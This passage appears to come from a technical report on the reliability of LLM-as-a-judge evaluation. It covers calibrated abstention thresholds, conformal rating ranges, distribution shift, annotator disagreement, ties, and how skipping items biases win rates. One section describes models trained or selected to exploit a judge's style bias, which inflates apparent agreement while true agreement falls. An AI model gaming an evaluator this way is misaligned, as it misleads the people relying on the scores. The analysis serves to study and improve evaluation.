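| GPT-OSS-120B, two stages | 70%, 96.8% | 64%, 95.4% | 72%, 97.1% | 69%, 96.3% |

A cascade of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, each using both stages, covered 81% of TL;DR and met the target in 94.2% of splits.

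### Problems with the reported gains

The two-stage method had higher coverage and a higher success rate in every comparison, but some of the published figures can't be right. One version measures the gap in plain average probability. The shortlist always contains the two candidates with the highest averages, because no judge ranked the preferred answer first often enough to reduce the list to one. Shortlisting therefore changes neither the verdict nor the gap, and the two methods can differ only in where they set the threshold.

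With this score, GPT-OSS-120B on TL;DR accepted 52% of items at 83% agreement in one stage and 63% at 87% agreement in two stages. Accepted verdicts that were correct would rise from 43% to 55% of all items, a gain of about 12 points from accepting only 11 points more. Rounding could explain the extra point, but every added verdict would still have to be correct, even though the judge was less confident about these items. The results for the other two judges on this dataset have the same problem.

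The success rates don't fit the averages either. In another one-stage version, Llama-3-8B's accepted verdicts on Chatbot Arena averaged 74% agreement, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across splits. The paper reports that agreement reached 81% in 47.6% of splits. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits that share to at most about 13% for any distribution with that average and standard deviation.

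The paper attributes the one-stage failures to non-monotone confidence, but the earlier proof showed that the exact bound with fixed-sequence testing holds even when confidence isn't monotone. Shortlisting may still help by removing weak candidates that distort some confidence scores. Measuring any gain would require rerunning the comparison.

The labels are another limitation, because no human chose among ten answers. The researchers started from datasets of pairwise preferences and treated the answer that humans preferred most often as the best. When a question had too few answers, other language models wrote more, each modelled on an answer that humans had not preferred. The aim was to keep the new answers worse than the preferred one, but no human checked that they were. This method may also have made the new answers easier to reject than serious attempts would have been.

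### Ratings with a range

When a judge rates a summary 3 and three annotators' ratings average 3.67, calling the judge's rating right or wrong loses information. The judge can instead give a range that should contain the human rating. Papers call the share of ranges that do so "coverage", in the conformal sense described earlier, but this report uses *hit rate* to avoid confusion.

The simplest method measures the gap between the judge's rating and the human one on each calibration item. With 99 items and a 90% target, it takes the 90th smallest gap, because 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that gap is 1.2, a judge's rating of 3 on a new item becomes a range from 1.8 to 4.2. If calibration and new items are exchangeable, such ranges contain the human rating at least 90% of the time, on average over calibration sets.

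Every item gets a range, so higher reliability requires wider ranges instead of more skipped items. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine methods, most of which vary the range's width using the probabilities the judge gives to the ratings 1 to 5. They tested three judges on the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, using half for calibration. When GPT-4o mini rated coherence on this four-point-wide scale, one method produced ranges 2.41 points wide on average with a hit rate of 83%, and another produced ranges 2.87 points wide with a hit rate of 93%.

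Results on 1,400 dialogue summaries were similar, with hit rates mostly close to 90%. Reasoning problems were harder. Of the methods tested with GPT-4o mini on four collections of about 200 items each, only two reached 90% on all four, and their ranges averaged 2.9 to 3.9 points wide, which excludes few ratings. With only about 100 calibration items per collection, most of the other methods missed the target until Sheng and colleagues extended the ranges to the nearest possible ratings.

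A developer can also turn a range into a verdict or a skip. Suppose the developer wants to know whether each summary deserves at least a 4. The answer is yes if the range is 4.3 to 5 and no if it is 2 to 3.7. A range from 3.5 to 4.5 includes scores on both sides of 4, so the developer can skip that item.

If a range contains the human rating, any decision it settles is right. So if 90% of the ranges contain the human rating, wrong decisions can make up at most 10% of *all* items. This limits generalised risk, but the error rate among accepted verdicts can be higher. If the ranges settle only 40% of the items, up to a quarter of those decisions could be wrong.

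### Why a narrow range may not mean a good judge

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) applied the simple method to whole-number ratings, so their judges returned a set of ratings such as {3, 4, 5}. They tested four judges on 240 SummEval summaries of 30 articles. GPT-4o mini appears in both studies, and the table shows its results at a 90% target.

| Criterion | Range width, Sheng and colleagues | Hit rate | Ratings in the set, Gupta and Kumar | Hit rate |
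|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.68 | 92% | 4.76 | 94% |
| Fluency | 0.91 | 91% | 4.99 | 99.5% |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 93% | 3.17 | 93% |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 93% | 4.51 | 97% |

The two studies disagree most about fluency and consistency, which have the narrowest ranges in Sheng and colleagues' study and the widest sets in Gupta and Kumar's. The difference probably comes from how each method uses the judge's rating. Human annotators found nearly all the summaries fluent, while GPT-4o mini's raw fluency ratings were off by almost two points on average. Sheng and colleagues' methods use the calibration labels to learn where human ratings cluster and place a short range there. Gupta and Kumar centre each set on the raw rating, so the set must cover almost the whole scale to include the human rating.

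Neither result shows that GPT-4o mini can distinguish a more fluent summary from a less fluent one. If 90% of human ratings lie between 4.3 and 5, a program that always returns that range will have a 90% hit rate without reading the summaries.

Using the midpoint of the range as a corrected rating reduced GPT-4o mini's average error on fluency from 1.98 points to 0.49, but raised its rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.22 to 0.33. On relevance, the midpoint's correlation was 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 from a probability-weighted average of the judge's ratings. Midpoints therefore help more with estimating human scores than with ranking summaries.

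### Using width to decide what to skip

Width can work like a confidence score only if wider sets go with larger errors. Gupta and Kumar report a correlation of 0.58 between width and error across all judges and criteria. Within a single criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Most of the pooled figure reflects differences between criteria, such as the wide sets and large errors on fluency. Those differences don't help a user who is rating every summary on relevance decide which ones to send to a human.

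Width carries so little information because, for a given judge, criterion and calibration set, the method extends every prediction set the same distance from the judge's rating. If that distance is one point, a rating of 3 gives {2, 3, 4}, while a rating of 5 gives the narrower set {4, 5} only because the scale ends at 5.

Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to give wide sets to the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the four criteria. They conclude that width measures how hard a summary is to judge. But judges that give similar ratings would also produce similar widths, so the correlations don't establish this.

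They suggest accepting a rating when its set contains at most two values and considering human annotation when it contains all five. If each set includes every rating within one point of the judge's, this rule would accept only summaries that the judge rated 1 or 5. The 90% hit rate also doesn't necessarily apply to the accepted items. For example, if a fifth of the sets are narrow and 70% of those contain the human rating, while 95% of the wide ones do, the overall hit rate is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 90%. A user who wants a guarantee for narrow sets can treat width as a confidence score and calibrate a threshold on it with the exact bound.

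Combining several judges doesn't automatically make width more informative. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) averages the endpoints of the judges' ranges, giving more weight to judges with a better record, and then uses separate labelled items to adjust all the averaged ranges by the same amount. The final range is meant to reflect disagreement between judges, but the width of an averaged range is the average of the individual widths, however far apart the ranges are. With equal weights, ranges of 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 average to 3 to 4, the same result as if both judges had given 3 to 4. A user who wants to skip items on which judges disagree would have to measure the distance between their ratings separately.

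## Tests in which conditions change after calibration

A threshold that meets its target on one kind of data can miss it on another, and none of the guarantees described so far prevents this. Thresholds still met their targets in two tests with mild changes, one with new chatbots and one with newer web pages. Larger changes in the task caused many misses.

### Why the guarantees need exchangeable items

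The exact bound limits the judge's risk only on items from the same source as the calibration set. If new items come from elsewhere, the calibration set alone provides no information about their risk. Jung and colleagues therefore assume that all items are independent draws from one distribution. Badshah and colleagues assume exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition. Sheng and colleagues define exchangeability to mean that shuffling the calibration and new items together would leave their joint distribution unchanged.

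This condition often fails in practice. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that researchers build calibration sets to study a judge's errors, while the items to be judged reflect realistic use, so the proportion of each true label can differ between the two.

In an invented example, the target is 90% agreement with humans on the pairs the judge accepts. The judge accepts 80% of easy pairs and agrees with humans on 95% of those. It accepts 30% of hard pairs and agrees on 70% of those. The share of hard pairs then grows from 20% to 60%, while the judge and its threshold stay the same.

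| 1,000 pairs | Easy pairs accepted | Hard pairs accepted | Coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 640 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 70% | 650/700 = 92.9% |
| Later use | 320 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 50% | 430/500 = 86.0% |

The judge misses the target when more than 40% of pairs are hard. A larger calibration set wouldn't help, because it would only measure the old mixture of easy and hard pairs more precisely.

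Such misses can happen even when scores are perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example with scores spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, a threshold of 0.8 gave 90% agreement because high scores offset low ones. If later scores all fall between 0.8 and 0.9, the judge answers every item and agrees with humans on only about 85%. A threshold of 0.9 would keep agreement at 90% or higher for any mix of scores, as long as they stayed calibrated, but it would halve coverage on the original items.

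Without new labels, a user can't be sure that scores have stayed calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with two hypothetical cases. In both, all new items look identical and get the same score, but the judge is right on 25% of them in one case and 75% in the other. A user who has only the old labels and the new unlabelled items sees the same data in both cases. Whatever probability the user assigns to the judge being right on the new items, it is off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one case.

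### New chatbots from the same source

Jung and colleagues divided the models in Chatbot Arena into two groups, then calibrated their cascade on answers from one group and tested it on answers from the other. The fourth column compares coverage in this test with coverage under their ordinary random splits.

| Target | Average agreement | Coverage | Coverage lost | Guarantee success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
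| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 8.5 points | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 7.0 points | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 7.8 points | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 16.3 points | 90.7% |

The cascade met every target in more than 90% of splits. At the 90% target, the loss of coverage was a third of the verdicts, though Jung and colleagues describe the loss as small.

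The procedure sets thresholds from calibration items alone, so the loss can't have come from the method becoming more cautious in response to the new chatbots. Perhaps the calibration group was harder to judge, or the judges were less confident about the test group. If the groups were swapped, a threshold from the easier group would apply to the harder one, and agreement could suffer instead. The researchers don't make clear whether they regrouped the chatbots for each of the 1,000 splits, which would have tested both directions, or grouped them only once, which may have tested only the favourable one.

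As in the random splits, average agreement was surprisingly close to the targets. At the 90% target, it was only 90.1%, even though 90.7% of splits succeeded.

This was a mild change. Chatbot Arena visitors still supplied both the questions and the labels, and a random division probably puts weak and strong chatbots in both groups.

### Three months of changing search results

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, whose judge searches the web when it is unsure, tested the effect of changes in search results over time. The researchers repeated the searches for 2,000 TriviaQA and 2,000 HotpotQA questions about three months later. They kept the original thresholds and had Qwen3-8B judge the same answers using the new results.

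According to the paper, the retrieved pages changed substantially. It measures overlap by dividing the number of pages in both top-three lists by the number in either, so two lists that share two pages have an overlap of 0.5. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. When the measure also took rank into account, the overlap fell to 0.30 and 0.24.

| Highest tolerated risk | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA coverage | HotpotQA risk | HotpotQA coverage |
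|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% → 4% | 12% → 17% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 10% | 8% → 9% | 63% → 68% | 5% → 3% | 4% → 2% |
| 15% | 14% → 13% | 91% → 94% | 13% → 13% | 49% → 49% |
| 20% | 16% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 18% → 18% | 74% → 72% |

Average risk stayed below every limit, and coverage moved by at most about six points. But only the evidence for uncertain items changed, while the questions, answers, judge and labels stayed the same. Both question sets are several years old, and many of their answers are settled facts. Questions about current prices or office-holders would be a harder test. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* states that a new task, judge or answering model requires recalibration.

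### Larger changes of task

Researchers had found confidence unreliable on unfamiliar data before AI judges became common. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model on one set of questions and tested it on a mixture of that set and five others. The model could answer 48% of questions at 80% accuracy when its own probability was used as the measure of confidence. Using a separate predictor of its errors raised the share answered to 56% at the same accuracy. Training that predictor on some unfamiliar questions helped, even though they came from a different source than the test questions.

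Judges' confidence also varies between datasets. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, had six judges compare answers from two Llama 2 models. All six were more confident on the test set of PandaLM, a collection of less familiar tasks, than on MT-Bench, by 0.053 on average. GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.81 on PandaLM and 0.70 on MT-Bench. A fixed confidence threshold would probably accept more verdicts on PandaLM, but the comparison doesn't show whether those verdicts were more often right.

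In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured missed targets directly. They set a risk limit of 10% and δ = 0.10, and used the exact bound with fixed-sequence testing, as Jung and colleagues did. Their models chose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news article or the intent of a bank customer's message. After calibration on six tasks, they tested the models on nine changed datasets. Some had new subjects, and others had reworded options or an extra option that nearly duplicated an existing one. With three training runs, this gave 27 tests per model.

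| Model and confidence score | Coverage | Average risk | Tests above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, probability of chosen option | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, probability of chosen option | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

Unlucky calibration sets can't explain the 15 misses, which were spread evenly over the three training runs. The learned score did better, probably because it also accounts for the number of options. A probability of 0.5 means something different with 77 options than with two. With the 4B model's probability score, average risk was below the limit, although five tests exceeded it.

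On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, no threshold would have made the smaller model reliable at useful coverage. Even among its 5% most confident choices, 30% to 60% were wrong. Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some items, leaving only wrong choices. Using the plain probability, both models still accepted a choice on about 65% of these items. The closest equivalent to such an item for a judge is a pair that humans would call a tie.

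The best remedy in these tests was to apply the stricter of two thresholds everywhere. Saeed and colleagues chose one threshold on the original tasks and the other on two different tasks. With the learned score, using the stricter threshold reduced the misses to three for the smaller model and two for the larger. They found this rule while analysing the results, so it still needs a test on new data. The experiments also used small models and objective labels, so the miss rates don't carry over to strong judges of human preferences.

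### Borrowed corrections and reweighting

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction to a judge's stated confidence, fitted on one task, still works on another. The eight tasks included mathematics, coding and summarisation. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to turn scores into probabilities, made the probabilities less accurate than the raw scores in 34% of 448 transfers. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task made them less accurate in 9%.

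That comparison changes both the method and the labels. Platt scaling did harm in 12% of transfers with 16 labels from the new task, while temperature scaling did harm in 13% when fitted on the old task. New labels therefore helped Platt scaling a great deal, but temperature scaling, a simpler correction, did almost as well without them. Corrections fitted on the old task may be riskier for stronger judges, whose raw scores need less correction. Across four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 55% of transfers.

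Most of these corrections keep the items in the same order, so a user who resets the threshold on new labels loses nothing, but one who keeps a fixed threshold can lose many verdicts. At a threshold of 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks reduced average coverage from 74% to 37%. Each task had only 40 items with automatic labels, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer. A fixed threshold can cause similar problems across languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues report very large differences in acceptance rates when judges score answers one at a time, in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*.

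Reweighting makes old labels resemble the new data. In the example with easy and hard pairs, the share of easy pairs fell from 80% to 40%, so each gets a weight of 0.5. The share of hard pairs rose from 20% to 60%, so each gets a weight of 3. Weighted agreement among the accepted calibration pairs is then

(608 × 0.5 + 42 × 3) / (640 × 0.5 + 60 × 3) = 430 / 500 = 86%

This is exactly the agreement in later use, and the calculation needs no new labels. Weighting reduces precision, because the 700 accepted pairs now carry about as much information as 357 equally weighted ones. The weighted error count is also no longer binomial, so the exact bound doesn't apply without modification.

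Reweighting works only if agreement within each type of item stays the same and the old data contain every type in the new data. Afrin and Shihab estimated weights from the words in the questions, but the old and new tasks had almost nothing in common. The weights came out nearly equal and changed nothing. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* instead weights items by a few features that explain the judge's errors. It reports that when the topic or the evaluated model changes, its ranges of ratings have hit rates closer to the target than those of other methods. The method adjusts ranges, so its results don't show how well a threshold for declining to answer would carry over.

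### Answers written to please the judge

A developer may train a model on a judge's verdicts, or generate many answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. Either practice can change the answers being judged even if the prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls it a transport failure when the new answers interact with the judge's bias toward a certain style or length, and a given score no longer means what it did at calibration.

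Suppose a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 calibration pairs. In 540 of them, one answer is better in substance, and the judge agrees with humans on 95%. In the other 60, the judge prefers an answer for its style and agrees with humans on 60%. Overall agreement is 91.5%. After training, the new model writes in the style the judge prefers, and the judge accepts 800 of 1,000 pairs, half of them because of style. If the agreement rate for each kind of pair stays the same, overall agreement falls to 77.5% while coverage rises from 60% to 80%. The figures a user can see without labels all seem to improve, whereas with hard items the fall in coverage at least gave a warning.

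The evidence on what happens to a calibrated threshold during training is indirect. Xie and colleagues found that Llama2-70B gave answers from the smaller Llama2-7B an average rating of 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 9, with a confidence of 0.95, compared with averages of 6.5 and 0.65 for all six judges. Xie and colleagues suggest that the judge favours a familiar style, but Llama2-70B may simply be generous and confident with every model. According to Saeed and colleagues, *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that passing uncertain items to a stronger judge worked less well when the answers were written in a style designed to mislead. A direct test would collect human labels at several stages of training and report coverage and agreement at each.

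*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same calibration to correct two models' scores can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence.

### Checking a threshold in use

All of these tests used benchmarks or purpose-built data. In a product, the questions, the users and the evaluated models can all change at once. A useful record of a deployed judge would include both coverage and agreement on a random sample of accepted verdicts, because coverage can rise or fall when agreement falls.

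The smaller the fall, the larger that sample must be. Suppose the user tests whether risk has risen above 10%, accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real problem. By the usual normal approximation, the user needs about 55 human labels to detect the fall to 77.5% and about 430 to detect the fall to 86%. The larger number is close to the 500 labels Jung and colleagues used for calibration, so a user who suspects a small change may do better to recalibrate straight away.

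## Which items are skipped, and what that does to an overall score

A study with human annotators found that people disagree more about the pairs a judge skips than about the pairs it accepts. The skipped pairs therefore differ from the rest, so a win rate based only on accepted verdicts can be wrong even if all those verdicts are right. A user who needs an overall score has to either get information about the skipped pairs from people or keep all the verdicts and correct the total.

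### People disagree more about skipped pairs

Jung and colleagues took 600 random pairs from Chatbot Arena and had three to five people label each one. The 21 annotators, recruited online, all had a university degree and had passed a test on the labelling guidelines. For each pair, the researchers calculated the share of annotators who chose the more popular answer. They then compared the pairs their method skipped at a 90% target with the pairs it judged.

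| Average | Skipped pairs | Judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the more popular answer | 0.815 | 0.902 |
| Length ratio of the two answers | 0.242 | 0.245 |
| Word overlap between the two answers | 0.623 | 0.592 |

The difference in human agreement is statistically significant (p < 0.00000001), but the other two differences are not. Jung and colleagues conclude that the judges skip pairs that people also find subjective, and find no evidence that the judges rely on superficial features.

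The evidence for the first part is good, but the second part is less certain because the study tested only two superficial features and the result for word overlap was borderline. Jung and colleagues report its p-value only as above 0.10, and their averages and variances suggest it was not far above. Skipped pairs had slightly more overlap, which is plausible because similar answers are harder to tell apart.

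An agreement of 0.815 also needs a baseline. With three annotators and two options, at least two always agree, so even random votes would average 0.75. If a share p of all people prefer the more popular answer, three annotators are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), and otherwise they split two to one. The expected share is then

1 × [1 − 3p(1 − p)] + ⅔ × 3p(1 − p) = 1 − p(1 − p)

An average of 0.815 corresponds to p ≈ 0.75, and 0.902 to p ≈ 0.89. These figures are rough because they treat all pairs in a group as alike, and because some pairs had more than three annotators. Still, about three people in four preferred the same answer on a typical skipped pair, so a better judge could have given a useful verdict on many of the skipped pairs.

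The skipped and accepted items also overlap in how much annotators agreed on them. In two examples from TL;DR, the cascade skipped a pair of summaries on which 75% of annotators agreed, and Mistral-7B accepted a pair on which only 60% did.

### How much agreement a few votes can show

Even a judge that always picks the answer most people prefer will sometimes disagree with the human label, because a small group of annotators may happen to favour the other answer. The table shows the highest expected agreement between such a judge and the human labels.

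| People who prefer the more popular answer | One person's vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 89% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

Chatbot Arena has one vote per pair. If the judged pairs in the annotator study are typical, even an ideal judge would match only about 89% or 90% of those votes. The cascade's average agreement at the same target was just over 90%. Sampling error or differences between the paid annotators and the site's visitors could explain the small excess. But the judges could reach that figure only by making almost no mistakes, which is another reason to suspect that the published results are too favourable.

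The number of votes per pair also affects which targets are possible. If 89% of people prefer the more popular answer on every accepted pair, single votes won't reliably support a 90% target however many pairs are labelled, but majority votes of three could. But with a fixed labelling budget, collecting three votes per pair leaves only a third as many calibration pairs.

### Ties and items with several reasonable labels

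Many of the test sets described earlier leave out ties, though Auto-J keeps them. Leaving out ties can make a judge look more reliable than it will be on new pairs.

Suppose 80 of 100 new pairs have a clear winner and 20 are ties, and the judge must choose A or B whenever it answers. It answers 50 of the 80 clear pairs and gets 45 right, so a test set without ties would show 90% agreement. If it also answers five of the ties, and those answers count as errors, agreement falls to 45 of 55, or 82%. A user who expects ties should therefore keep them in the calibration set and decide in advance whether choosing a winner in a tied pair counts as an error.

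Ties are one case of rating indeterminacy, in which a single person considers more than one rating reasonable (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*). This can happen when, for example, the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely. If the form allows only one answer, the data don't record that another answer also seemed reasonable.

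Two comments can have the same ratings for different reasons. Suppose 60% of annotators label each comment toxic. For the first comment, 60% consider only "toxic" reasonable and 40% only "not toxic". For the second, 20% consider only "toxic" reasonable, while 80% accept both labels and split evenly when forced to choose. A moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic has support from 60% of annotators for removing the first comment and from all of them for removing the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the task tells annotators what to do when several ratings seem reasonable.

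This can change which judge seems best. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh under forced-choice ratings. When Guerdan and colleagues allowed several reasonable ratings per comment, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched human decisions 30% less well. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 tasks and nine judges, and finds that the usual approach can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse.

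These results depend on how often someone who chose one rating would also have accepted the other. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume this rate, and they tried a range of values based on the judges' own behaviour. The experiments show that rankings can change a great deal, but measuring the actual change would require asking annotators for all the ratings they consider reasonable.

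Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option where possible. Otherwise, they suggest asking annotators to mark every reasonable rating, at least for a small sample. In their experiments, labelling 100 items both ways was enough to get most of the benefit. A "tie" or "maybe" option would also be useful when people label skipped items, because a forced choice between two equally good answers adds little information.

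### How correct verdicts can give a wrong win rate

Suppose model A competes against model B on 100 questions, and the judge gives a verdict on only 60 of them. To separate the effect of skipping from that of errors, assume that every verdict matches the human label.

| | Pairs | A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Skipped | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 62 | 62% |

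The accepted verdicts put A's win rate at 70%, although its true win rate is 62%. With W for a win rate and φ for coverage, the same step that gave the earlier identity for agreement gives the size of the error:

W_acc − W_all = (1 − φ) × (W_acc − W_skip) = 0.40 × (70% − 50%) = 8 points

A stricter threshold would make the accepted verdicts more reliable, but it could increase the error in the overall score because the judge would skip more pairs. Calibration doesn't help either, since it controls only how often accepted verdicts match human labels.

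Skipping tends to exaggerate the better model's lead, because the judge is more likely to skip close pairs, and the two models split those wins more evenly. It can also reverse the result. If model A won 33 of the 60 accepted pairs but only 12 of the 40 skipped ones, it would appear to win 55% of the time when its true win rate was 45%. This could happen if A did better on easy questions and worse on difficult ones.

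Differences in coverage between models can also distort leaderboard comparisons. Suppose model C also has a true win rate of 62% against B, but the judge accepts 90 of its 100 pairs. If C wins 57 of those and five of the ten skipped pairs, its accepted win rate is 63%. A would then rank well above C even though both have the same true win rate against B.

Without information about the skipped pairs, a user can conclude only that A won between 42 and 82 of the 100 pairs. The width of this range always equals the share of skipped pairs, so readers who see coverage reported beside a win rate can tell how far off that rate could be, even if the accepted verdicts are correct.

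A similar problem can affect scores that judges give to individual answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that also see images, let judges reply "N/A" to deliberately altered items and excluded items with that reply from the scores. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL replied "N/A" to nearly half of the items in one broad category, while LLaVA-Critic rarely did. Declining may well be the right response to such items, but it means the three judges' scores are based on different sets of items.

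### When some groups are skipped more often

Skipping can also affect some kinds of items more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this in image and text classifiers, using five datasets in which a misleading clue usually points to the right label. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a classifier trained on chest X-rays may learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

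Skipping raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy benefited less or not at all. On MultiNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell as the classifier skipped more items, because its most confident answers for that group were wrong more often than its less confident ones.

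Jones and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the same numbers of right and wrong answers were accepted at random, without regard to group. The worst group would have done better than it did when the classifier's confidence determined which answers were accepted. Training the classifier to be about equally accurate on every group largely solved the problem, but this required group labels during training.

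A judge with a strong length bias could fail in the same way. It may be confidently wrong when the shorter answer is better, and a stricter threshold would remove its uncertain verdicts but keep these errors. Newer judges may be less prone to this. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for longer answers among cheap models but none among the most capable ones.

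Apart from the differences in acceptance rates between languages mentioned earlier, there is little direct evidence on how often AI judges skip different groups of items. Other studies measure reliability without skipping. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), judge and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed with one another fairly well on whether an answer was a refusal but poorly on its cultural sensitivity. Judges will skip the less reliable groups more often if their confidence reflects these differences; otherwise, the accepted verdicts for those groups will contain more errors.

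An overall target can hide such errors. Suppose a judge accepts 500 English pairs with 92% agreement and 50 Farsi pairs with 70% agreement. Together, 495 of 550 verdicts are right, or 90%. A user who needs 90% in each language can calibrate a separate threshold for each, but this takes more labels. With ten languages and a total error level of 0.10, the exact bound requires at least 44 accepted calibration pairs per language, even if the judge makes no errors on them.

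Separate thresholds also leave coverage unequal, so languages in which the judge is less reliable will count for less in the total. A user can calculate a win rate for each language and weight it by that language's share of all pairs. This restores the original mix of languages, but each language may still be missing close pairs.

### Sending skipped items to people

If people label all 40 skipped pairs in the example, the total is 42 + 20 = 62 wins, which is correct. Every pair also gets a label, which helps users who need individual verdicts, for instance to train another model. But at 60% coverage, a million pairs would require 400,000 human labels.

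One person's label is also less reliable on skipped pairs. If the annotator study is typical, a single label matches the more popular opinion on these pairs only about 75% of the time, and the majority of three labels matches that opinion about 84% of the time. The earlier example, in which human follow-up made 94 of 100 labels correct, counted every human label as correct.

A user who needs only the win rate can label a random sample of the skipped pairs. Suppose A wins half of a sample of 100. The estimate is then 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 50% = 62%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. A sample of 400 would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

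This calculation assumes that the accepted verdicts are right. If 10% of them are wrong and all the errors favour the same model, they shift the total by 0.60 × 10% = 6 points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a target for agreement doesn't constrain their direction. The user therefore also needs human labels on some accepted pairs.

### Correcting the total from known error rates

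Another approach is to have the judge give a verdict on every pair and correct the total afterwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, published at ICML 2026, adapts a formula that Rogan and Gladen developed in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses two rates:

- q₁ is the share of A's true wins that the judge gives to A.
- q₀ is the share of A's true losses that the judge gives to the other model.

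If A's true win rate is θ, the judge gives A the share p of all verdicts, where

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

The first term counts wins the judge recognised, and the second counts losses it mistook for wins. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose human labels show that q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.70. With a true win rate of 62%, the judge gives A 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.30 = 67.2% of the verdicts. The corrected win rate is

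(0.672 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.372 / 0.60 = 62%

The formula corrects for wrong verdicts but not for missing ones. If it were applied only to accepted pairs, it would give the win rate on those pairs, which is 70% in the example. The judge therefore has to answer every pair, including those on which it does little better than guessing.

In the paper's test on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1-mini judged six models, and the correction reduced the average error in every model's win rate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

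The intervals are wide because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J. When J is 0.60, an error of 3 points in the numerator becomes an error of 5 points in the win rate. It might therefore be better to estimate the win rate directly from the human labels used to estimate q₀ and q₁. The paper derives how accurate the judge must be for the correction to be more precise than this direct estimate. For a win rate near 50% and equal error rates on wins and losses, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

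### When error rates differ between models

The correction remains valid if A's true win rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates on true wins and true losses stay the same. A developer could then label one calibration set and reuse it to correct the scores of many models.

Fiedler shows why this is risky. Suppose A and C both have a true win rate of 62%, but the judge is biased against C's style and recognises only 80% of C's wins. If it also counts 30% of C's losses as wins, it gives C 0.62 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.30 = 61% of the verdicts. Correcting that figure with A's error rates gives C a win rate of 0.31 / 0.60, or about 52%. The correction therefore widens the apparent gap between two equally good models from about six points to ten.

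Such differences occur in practice. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and being cautious when it is low or varies between models. Estimating J separately requires labels for each model, so sharing labels between models saves much less labelling, at least at first.

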